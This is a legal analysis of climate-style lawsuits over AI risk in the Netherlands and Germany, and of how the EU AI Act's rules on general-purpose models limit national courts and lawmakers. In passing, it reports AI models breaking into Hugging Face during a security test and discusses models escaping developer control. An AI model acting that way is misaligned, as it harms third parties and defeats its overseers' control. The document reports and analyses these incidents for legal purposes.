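# Lawsuits over AI risk in the Netherlands and Germany: the limits set by the EU AI Act and by foreign developers

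## What kind of lawsuit is at issue, and why does EU law stand in its way?

Lawsuits over AI risk belong to a wider group of cases in which people ask a court to make someone act against a danger before it has done most of its harm. The best-known of these cases concern the climate. In the Netherlands, the foundation Urgenda won an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In the German case known as Neubauer, the activist Luisa Neubauer and other complainants, several of them minors, persuaded the Federal Constitutional Court that part of the national climate statute violated their rights.

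Advanced AI fits the comparison because the feared harm is also large, mostly in the future and from many sources. But the European Union itself regulates the most capable AI models, through the AI Act of 2024, and nearly all the companies that build them are in the United States or China. Most of the legal difficulty comes from these two facts, which a Dutch or German judge cannot change.

### Urgenda

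Urgenda asked the Dutch courts to order the state to reduce emissions from Dutch soil by 40 per cent, or failing that 25 per cent, by the end of 2020, compared with 1990. The District Court in The Hague ordered a reduction of at least 25 per cent in 2015, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) rejected the state's last appeal on 20 December 2019 and published the judgment in English the next month.

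The judgment rests on two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, Article 2 on the right to life and Article 8 on private and family life. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which interprets the convention, has long held that these articles not only restrain the state but also impose positive obligations, which are duties to protect people, including from dangers that private industry or nature creates. According to the Dutch judges, such an obligation arises when there is a "real and immediate risk" to people and the state knows of it. "Immediate" means that the risk threatens the persons concerned directly, though it may take decades to materialise; one Strasbourg case that the judges cited dealt with pollution that might appear only in twenty to fifty years. The obligation can protect a whole population, and it applies even if the harm is uncertain. When such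 a risk exists, the state must take suitable and timely measures, but it may choose which ones, and they need not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden.

Much in that list would help someone planning an AI case, but the first difficulty is the word "real". The Dutch state never disputed that dangerous climate change threatened, or that it had to help prevent it. It disputed only that human rights law obliged it to do so and to cut emissions by 25 per cent. The judges called the situation exceptional partly for that reason. A government defending an AI case would probably concede much less.

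The 25 per cent figure also came from outside the courtroom. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published a scenario in which developed countries would have to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 to keep warming within two degrees. Climate conferences repeated the range for years. The Dutch government aimed for 30 per cent until 2011, then lowered its target to the EU's 20 per cent and never explained why the lower figure was still responsible. The judges treated the bottom of the international range as an absolute minimum.

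Under Dutch law, a civil court can order anyone with a legal duty, including the state, to perform it. But it may not order the legislature to pass a law with a particular content. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands gave two reasons: whether such a law is desirable is a political question, and a statute would also bind people who took no part in the lawsuit. In its view, neither reason applies to an order that sets a result and leaves the means open, even if most of the possible means would require legislation. A court may also declare that a failure to legislate is unlawful, or refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty provision. Urgenda could therefore get an order to cut emissions by a set percentage by a set date, but not one to pass a statute closing the coal-fired power stations.

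Other Dutch plaintiffs have since taken up the approach. NH Nieuws' *Rechtszaak tegen Nederlandse Staat om PFAS-vervuiling* describes a claim by eleven organisations over PFAS, a group of persistent and often toxic chemicals. Their lawyers compare the case to Urgenda and, as in that case, target the state rather than the industry. A foundation of care workers and patients is suing the state over waiting lists in mental health care, partly on human rights grounds. Metro's *De Staat voor het eerst aangeklaagd om lange wachttijden in de ggz* (2026) puts the number of people waiting at more than 100,000, of whom 48,368 have waited longer than the maximum of 14 weeks agreed in 2005. Like Urgenda, the mental health case has an agreed figure against which a court can measure the state's performance. AI risk has no such figure, and a court would need one, or an equivalent, to order a result.

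### Neubauer

The German complainants also won, but not on the argument most like Urgenda's. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, protects life and physical integrity. German courts derive from it a protective duty (*Schutzpflicht*), the constitutional form of a positive obligation. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) extends this duty to the risks of climate change, whoever causes them. The case note *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026) describes a 2025 case about American drone operations that used the Ramstein air base. In that case, the same court accepted that a protective duty can, under certain conditions, arise even when the facts extend beyond Germany.

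The judges recognised the duty but found no breach of it. They review compliance only to a limited extent, because a duty to protect does not specify how the legislature must protect. They will find a violation if the legislature has taken no precautions at all, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if the measures fall significantly short of the protection required. Letting the climate change and merely adapting to the consequences would have been completely inadequate. The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, with a 55 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 and a commitment to pursue neutrality by 2050, met this standard, even though the judges saw signs that the pace was too slow to limit warming to 1.5 degrees and two studies predicted that Germany would miss the 2030 target.

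The successful argument was about freedom. Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and the court reads this as an obligation to reach climate neutrality. Germany can emit only a limited amount before then. If it used up most of that amount by 2030, the state would afterwards have to restrict almost every activity that uses fossil energy, abruptly and severely. The judges held that fundamental rights protect people now against having that burden postponed to later in their lives. The legislature therefore had to settle in good time how emissions reductions would continue.

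The order is narrow. The court declared two provisions of the Act incompatible with fundamental rights insofar as they lacked adequate rules for updating the reduction targets from 2031. It gave the legislature until 31 December 2022 to enact such rules and left the existing provisions in force in the meantime. It awarded the complainants part of their costs and rejected the rest of their claims. The court can also declare a law void, as the Ecologic Institute points out in a brief on the case, but voiding the targets would have left the complainants with less climate protection than they already had.

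It is unclear how much of this reasoning applies to AI. The protective duty does, because Article 2(2) is not limited to the climate, but the climate complainants lost on that ground. The argument from freedom relied on Article 20a and on a stock of emissions that can be roughly counted, and AI has no equivalent of either. An AI complainant would have the best chance if the legislature had done nothing at all, but the government could reply that the EU has legislated.

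Climate litigants still use the German route. Rhein-Zeitung's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* reports a new complaint from late November 2026 by the environmental association BUND. The complaint builds on the 2021 ruling and challenges three laws, on heating, gas-fired power stations and carbon dioxide storage.

### Suing the state or suing the developer

The plaintiffs in Urgenda and Neubauer sued the state. A plaintiff worried about AI could instead sue a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. The convention and the Basic Law primarily bind public authorities, so a claim against a company would normally rest on the private-law duty of care, the duty to avoid unreasonable danger to others. The court order would also differ, because a judge can order a company to stop what it is doing, rather than order a state to protect its residents.

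On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofit organisations sued the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of SpaceX, in San Francisco. They accuse the companies of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, and they quote the companies' own executives as evidence. They want an injunction that would stop the five companies from developing or deploying anything more powerful than their best existing systems, and from launching programs designed to improve themselves autonomously, as reported in 24 часа's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, a Bulgarian account of Politico's reporting.

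The claim rests on California's unfair competition law, a general statute. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the plaintiffs say the threat forced them to divert resources from other work. The case will test, among other things, whether that is enough to let them sue. The court had not ruled when Ekonomist's Turkish report *Yapay zekâ şirketlerine "frenle" davası* described the claim.

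Public authorities have also sued. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, as Nieuws.nl's *Californië klaagt OpenAI aan om AI-veiligheid* reports.

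None of these cases is against a government. One reason may be that under American constitutional law the state has no general duty to protect people from private dangers; the US Supreme Court declined to find one in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* in 1989. Dutch and German plaintiffs can invoke such a duty against their own state. But by the end of November 2026, no publicly known suit had asked a court to make the Dutch or German state protect people from advanced AI, or asked a court in either country to halt a frontier developer's work.

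### Where the frontier developers are

All five defendants in San Francisco are American companies. Most other companies near the frontier are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google does much of its AI research in London, but the United Kingdom has left the EU. The EU company closest to the frontier is Paris-based Mistral AI, founded in 2023, whose models trail the strongest American ones.

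Neither Germany nor the Netherlands has a company of even that rank in this field. The Netherlands has ASML, which builds the lithography machines that makers of advanced chips depend on, and it is setting up a system of AI supervision. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels* (2026), a government announcement of 20 April, presents a draft law under which existing regulators would each supervise AI in their own domain, coordinated by the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure. This supervision covers AI systems in use, such as high-risk applications and chatbots, but not the providers of the large models underneath them.

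Germany recently founded a national AI safety institute to identify security-relevant risks early. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026) reported in September that the federal government took warnings about AI very seriously and that a spokesman favoured a solution among the G7 countries. A plaintiff might well quote the first statement to show that the state knows of the risk, but the second implies that the remedy lies outside German legislation.

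### Primacy, harmonisation and pre-emption

The first relevant rule of EU law is primacy. Since its judgment in *Costa v ENEL* in 1964, the Court of Justice of the EU has held that EU law prevails over conflicting national law, and national courts must set the national rule aside. This applies to duties that judges have developed as well as to statutes. How much room national law has depends on how thoroughly the EU has regulated the matter.

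Under what lawyers call full harmonisation, national law may neither undercut EU rules nor exceed them. Toy safety is an example. An EU directive of 2009 limits the heavy metals that a toy may release, and no Member State may keep a toy off its market if the toy meets the directive's requirements. Germany considered its own older limits safer and asked the European Commission for permission to keep them. The Commission refused for arsenic, antimony and mercury, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2015. German courts therefore cannot hold toy makers to the old limits for those metals.

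Under minimum harmonisation, a country may set stricter rules than the EU's. For example, EU law guarantees workers four weeks of paid leave a year, but a Member State may grant six. EU climate law mostly leaves the same freedom, so a Dutch court could require a 25 per cent cut in emissions when the EU target was 20 per cent.

Pre-emption is the corresponding loss of power for national legislatures. In many fields, including the internal market, the EU and the Member States share the power to make laws, and the Member States lose theirs to the extent that the EU has used its own. A protocol to the EU treaties limits this loss to the matters that the EU measure actually governs, so much litigation is about which matters a measure covers.

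The AI Act is largely an internal market measure. Among other things, it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems, and it leaves the supervision of their providers to the Commission. Suppose a Dutch court ordered the state to ensure that no highly capable model reached Dutch users without a stricter safety test than the Act requires. As in Urgenda, the order would name a result and leave the state to choose the means. But the state may no longer have the power to impose a licence, a compulsory national test or a ban. A suit against a developer could face the same problem if the court used the duty of care to demand more than the Act does. In Germany the problem would arise in the order itself, because the Constitutional Court would set the Bundestag a deadline for passing a law that EU law may not allow.

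## What does the AI Act demand of frontier developers, and which models escape it?

EU law displaces national law only on the matters it governs, so a Dutch or German court would need to know what the AI Act requires of frontier developers and what it leaves unregulated. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, set out in Chapter V, have applied since 2 August 2025. They require the developer of a highly capable model to assess and reduce its dangers. But the developer does not need a licence to release the model, and the Act does not limit how capable a model may be.

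### Models with systemic risk

The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider of a model. This is the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free. Every provider has some duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have more. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include models that could enable chemical, biological or nuclear attacks or large cyberattacks, or that could escape human control. The EU has therefore already regulated, at least in part, the danger that a plaintiff suing over AI risk would raise in court.

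The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model is still not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act, and it can change the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be well before training ends.

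This number determines which companies have the additional duties. It does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so claimants in an AI case cannot rely on it the way Urgenda relied on the 25 per cent.

### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, according to the text in *Article 53*, part of a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

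Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The article gives the Commission a contact in the EU but does not make the representative responsible for the model's safety.

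Article 55 contains the additional duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise from the model's development;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
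- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model's failed attempt to escape its developer's control would not obviously fit the definition.

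Most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to give the AI Office a report on each such model before releasing it. They also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, but they set most of the criteria themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories.

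The code is voluntary, and a company may comply with the Act in some other way. According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, signing does not create a legal presumption that the company complies, but the Commission has promised to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code. Article 55 of the Act requires testing but does not mention outside experts, so a plaintiff who accused a developer of breaking the law by testing only in-house would need more than the article's text. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but that requirement comes from the code, which also allows exceptions.

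### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission's powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. Articles 91 to 93 list the powers roughly from least to most severe.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model, including its source code if necessary.

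Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can ask the provider to take measures to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores any of these requests risks a fine.

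Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could pay up to 1.5 billion euros. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, for failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, for refusing access to a model, and for disregarding a measure under Article 93.

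None of these articles expressly allows the Commission to stop a developer from training a more powerful model. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern the supply of a model to others. The American organisations suing in San Francisco want development itself to stop, so even the strongest use of Article 93 would give them only part of what they want.

### Why the powers are exclusive

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which it exercises through the AI Office. So no Dutch or German authority may investigate or fine OpenAI for a poor risk assessment under Article 55. A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers if its own work under the Act requires it. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. A scientific panel of independent experts can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office an alert, and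 the office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers.

It is less clear what an ordinary resident can do. Article 85 allows anyone to complain to the relevant national market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The Future of Life Institute argues that this could include breaches by model providers, because the article is not limited to finished AI products. The authority would have to take the complaint into account and could pass it to the Commission. Even on this generous reading, the resident cannot compel the Commission to act.

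Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power only to enforce Chapter V. A recital (a paragraph of the preamble) in a later regulation describes the Commission's exclusive competence more broadly, "as regards general-purpose AI models". A government might well quote that phrase when asking a court to dismiss an AI case, but a recital cannot enlarge the article it describes. Article 88 does not itself settle what a Member State may still regulate or whether private parties may sue developers.

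### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

That later regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It amended the Act in July 2026 and affects frontier developers mainly through their products. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are the products people use. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models underneath it are general-purpose models. The Commission already had exclusive powers over the models.

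Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also had exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, and over systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT therefore falls under the AI Office. If a Dutch company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, Dutch authorities supervise the tool but not the model. The Omnibus left some systems with national authorities even when one company makes both the model and the system, including systems for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products such as medical devices.

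If a national authority suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaches the Act, it may ask the office to assess the matter and must give its reasons. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

For these systems the AI Office can also inspect business premises in the EU. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not demand the case file or question whether the inspection is necessary, and only the EU Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. These limits apply only to inspections, but they suggest that the EU legislature did not want national judges to supervise the AI Office.

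### Enforcement since August 2026

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has since added a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and it can consult the 60-member scientific panel. It has also opened online channels for complaints and whistleblowers (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

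The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August, which is more plausible because 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

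Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests were headed "Simple request for information". In its rules for AI systems, the Omnibus uses almost the same words for a request that a company need not answer, though any answer it gives must not be misleading. The rules for models seem stricter. Article 91 obliges the provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

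On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic additional questions about the summer's security incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had taken place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

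Some news reports called this an investigation, but Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first action and said investigations could follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work. On 2 December the Commission also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about apps that produce fake nude images, but under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By then there was no public record of an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine under Article 101.

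In court, a government can cite this record to show that the regulator has begun to use its powers, which makes it harder to argue that nobody is protecting the public. A plaintiff can answer that in four months of enforcement the regulator has asked questions but is not known to have ordered any developer to make a model safer. Neither point proves much yet, because the powers are so new.

### An American model sold in the EU

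Chapter V can apply to developers headquartered outside the EU, because Article 2(1) extends the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A model that an American company sells to Dutch businesses through an online interface clearly meets this definition.

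Under recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own AI system and offers that system in the EU. Chapter V therefore covers the model behind an American chatbot with German subscribers, even if nobody in Germany can license the model separately.

All the duties in Articles 53 to 55 apply to a model that exceeds the compute threshold. The main exception is temporary and gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but this does not exempt the commercial version of a model just because an army uses a special version.

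Who counts as the provider is less certain when a developer sells only in the United States and another company builds the model into a product for Europe. The Future of Life Institute thinks the original developer could still be the provider, though nobody has confirmed this in practice. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines make an exception for a developer that has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. The company that brings the model to Europe inside its product is then the provider.

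### Models that are still being tested

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about loss of control, because a dangerous model can do damage before its release, as happened when models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers argue instead that the Act covers only models already on the market.

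The wording of the Act favours the lawyers. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer whose model breaks out of a test has not supplied it to anyone. The official could point to the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a test meant to stay in a closed environment fits that description badly. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the Commission must show that the provider placed the model on the EU market.

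It has a better argument when the developer already sells an earlier version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the provider's later work on it counts as part of the same model. A new version built from a model already on the market might therefore fall under Chapter V while still in testing. Article 55 also requires providers to address risks that arise from development. These arguments help little if the developer has trained a new model from scratch.

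OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents, but that does not settle the dispute, because a company may report as a precaution without conceding that it had to.

### An American model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer in California trains a model above the threshold, never sells it, and uses it only in its own offices to write software and run experiments. The model could be more capable than anything on the market. Whether Chapter V applies to it depends largely on how much weight a court gives to recital 97.

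The recital exempts a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats this as a third condition, so the internal-use exception never applies to a model with systemic risk. On that reading, keeping the model to itself does not exempt the Californian company.

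The opposing argument begins with Article 2(1), which requires the provider to place the model on the EU market. Recital 97 applies where the provider has made a system available or put it into service. The Act defines putting into service as supply to a user or for the provider's own use *in the Union*, and the Californian offices are outside it. The Court of Justice has held since *Nilsson* in 1998 that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. Much of the company's work would also be research and development, which Article 2(8) excludes.

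The Act may also cover internal use on narrower grounds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can cover a model used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If the secret model checks every answer that the company's chatbot gives to Dutch customers, the service in the Netherlands depends on it, and it seems reasonable to treat the model and the service together. The connection is much weaker if the model only helps engineers design next year's chatbot. Almost all internal work contributes to some future product, so counting all of it would leave little of the exclusion for development.

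No court has decided between these readings. The narrow reading seems stronger for a model used only for research in the United States, because the binding articles support it. The Commission's position is more convincing if the model runs part of a European service or if staff in the company's Dublin office use it. The gap may help plaintiffs in one way, because the Act is less likely to displace national rules about a model it does not cover.

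### A Chinese open-weight model downloaded in Germany

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the developer's help. For example, a company in Hangzhou could upload a model's weights to a public website, and a software firm in Munich could download them.

The company has probably placed the model on the EU market, because the Act covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines give a public repository for direct download as an example. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the AI Office's requests in August, so the Commission evidently considers some of them subject to its authority.

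Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption, so whether a model qualifies depends on the compute threshold.

A capable model can stay below the threshold. DeepSeek stated that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token, a small piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The Commission could impose the additional duties on such a model only by designating it individually.

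Enforcement is harder still. The Commission can fine a Chinese company, but it may struggle to collect the money if the company has no assets in Europe. It can also ask the developer to withdraw the model, but even if the developer deletes the files from its website, the copy in Munich will keep working, as will any copies others have made from it.

If the Munich firm builds the model into a product, it becomes the provider of an AI system and has duties as such. This does not normally make it the provider of the model, and according to the European Commission, adapting the model does so only in exceptional cases. However, if the Chinese developer had clearly excluded the EU from distribution, the firm could become the model's provider by selling it in Europe as part of its product. The firm, a small software company, would then have to explain to the Commission how the developer trained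 the model.

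## What may a Member State still regulate?

A Dutch or German court can order the state only to do what the state still has the power to do. If the AI Act has removed the power to regulate AI, the government can simply answer that it has no power to act. Some scholars think the Act has removed nearly all of that power. Their argument is strong for AI systems on the EU market but weaker for models that a developer never sells, which are the models a plaintiff would most want national law to cover.

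### The treaty basis and recital 1

The EU may legislate only where its treaties allow it, so each EU law names the treaty articles it is based on. The AI Act names two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 16, on personal data, is the basis for a few provisions, mainly on police use of biometric identification. The rest of the Act, including the duties of frontier developers, is based on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, cites only Article 114.

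No treaty article gives the EU a general power to make AI safe or to protect fundamental rights. The legislature therefore had to justify the Act as a way of keeping trade open, which was also one of its real motives. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the EU feared that Member States would respond to public concern with their own AI rules and so fragment the market. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) argues that the EU now uses Article 114 to build a regulated market that embeds public interests such as fundamental rights. Such a law burdens companies but also protects them, because full harmonisation prevents Member States from imposing stricter rules.

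In recital 1 of the Act, the European Union (2024) states that the regulation ensures the free movement of AI-based goods and services, and so prevents Member States from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Read literally, this means that a Member State needs permission in the Act for every such restriction.

No article of the Act repeats that sentence, and under *Nilsson* recitals are not binding. But *Mitgliedstaatliche Regelungspflichten und -spielräume im Rahmen des geplanten AI Act* (2024), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that they still carry special weight in interpreting the articles. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, calls them "vitally important" because the Court of Justice interprets a text in the light of its declared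 purpose. In *Sturgeon* (2009), the court relied partly on a recital to give airline passengers compensation for long delays, although the regulation's articles expressly provided it only for cancellations and denied boarding. A government could therefore rely on recital 1 wherever the articles leave the matter open.

### A wide field and few duties

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued that the Act would prevent national lawmakers from regulating the sale of any AI system, including the many for which the EU had made no rules. The draft was meant to harmonise rules for the sale and use of AI systems, and its definition of these systems covered features of most software. Yet nearly all its duties applied to a much smaller group of high-risk systems.

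That is unusual for a product safety law. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, comparable EU laws do not normally harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements, so Member States can regulate those areas, subject to the treaty rules on free trade. Under the draft AI Act, a Member State that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market would have needed the Commission's permission, even though the draft contained no carbon limit.

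They also considered whether the Court of Justice might read the Act more narrowly, as it had read a tobacco directive in *Philip Morris* in 2016. Tobacco companies argued that the directive was invalid because it let Member States add their own packaging rules. The court upheld it, ruling that states could add rules only on the aspects of packaging the directive had not harmonised. But the directive stated that it covered "certain aspects" of packaging and referred repeatedly to aspects it left unregulated, while the draft AI Act had no such general wording.

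*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, makes the same argument about the Act as adopted. It concludes that the Act occupies almost the whole policy space for AI systems but regulates only a fraction of them, and so removes more regulation than it adds. The article criticises the public debate for concentrating on the Act's detailed requirements and overlooking its main effect, which is to displace national law. It does not object to harmonisation as such.

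The displacement may be less complete than that, for two reasons. First, the protocol on shared powers limits pre-emption to the elements that an EU act governs, and it is odd to say that an act governs the carbon footprint of software for which it sets no carbon rule. Second, the adopted text leaves Member States more room to legislate than the 2021 draft did. Article 5(5) lets them pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Article 50(6) preserves national transparency duties for organisations that use AI systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that courts might have to set aside French rules that make public authorities explain their algorithms, but Article 50(6) probably saves those rules.

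A government that says EU law prevents it from regulating can also cite these openings, because they suggest that the legislature left Member States free only where it chose to. The broad view of pre-emption therefore seems right for most rules on selling AI systems, but it is less certain for rules on using them. Even where the Act leaves room for national rules, a company can challenge a restriction under the treaty rules on free movement, and the state must then show that the restriction is proportionate.

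### General-purpose models on the market

Recital 1 and the abstract of the 2026 article both refer to AI systems, while the lawsuits covered here would mostly concern the models underneath them. The 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, so early criticism of its pre-emptive effect does not settle how far Chapter V pre-empts national law. A plaintiff could therefore argue that Member States may still regulate models.

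For models on the EU market, this argument is weak. Under Article 1(2), the Act lays down harmonised rules for placing general-purpose models on the market, and nothing in Chapter V allows a Member State to be stricter. If Germany required a government licence before any model above the compute threshold went on sale, it would regulate the same step as Chapter V, and a German court would have to set the requirement aside. A compulsory national safety test before release would probably fail for the same reason.

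A model below the threshold is a slightly harder case, because the Act requires no safety evaluation for it. The Netherlands probably still could not require one, because the Commission can already designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and a separate Dutch test would bypass that decision.

The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 makes national rules difficult even if the AI Act leaves room for them. Under the directive, an online service established in one Member State is mainly subject to that state's law. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that state is Ireland, because they serve European consumers through Irish companies. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general statutory duties on platforms established elsewhere in the EU. A state may restrict a particular service for reasons such as public security or health, but except in urgent cases it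 must first notify the Commission and ask the home state to act. A Dutch measure against one demonstrably dangerous chatbot might satisfy these conditions, but a Dutch statute for all chatbots would not.

### Models that never reach the market

Suppose an American developer uses its data centre near Frankfurt to train and run a powerful model for its own research. Germany wants to require the company to isolate the model from the internet during tests and to report any escape to a German authority. Whether Germany may do so depends on what it means for the Act not to apply.

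It seems natural that national law should apply to a model outside the Act, and the Act's text offers good support for this view. For models, Article 1(2) refers only to their placing on the market, and Article 2(8) states that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before then. A law that does not apply to an activity does not obviously prevent Member States from regulating it. The treaty basis also supports this view. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because Article 114 gives the EU no general power to regulate the market. A measure must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and a model that nobody trades has at most an indirect connection with trade.

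The opposing view is that the legislature chose to leave this activity free of regulation. According to the recitals, the Act should support innovation and not undermine research, and national rules on research would defeat that aim. Recital 1 also lists development among the things that Member States may not restrict. Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with applicable Union law but does not mention national law. Article 2(3), which excludes military uses, expressly preserves the Member States' powers over national security, so a company could argue that the legislature deliberately made no similar reservation for research.

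Recital 1 covers the development of *systems* and Article 1(2) covers the marketing of *models*, so neither mentions the training of a model, which favours Germany. But a model becomes part of a system once the company adds components such as a user interface, and an internal assistant that engineers use every day is probably a system already. Germany would have to regulate the model's training and testing without also regulating the tools built around it, which may be hard in practice.

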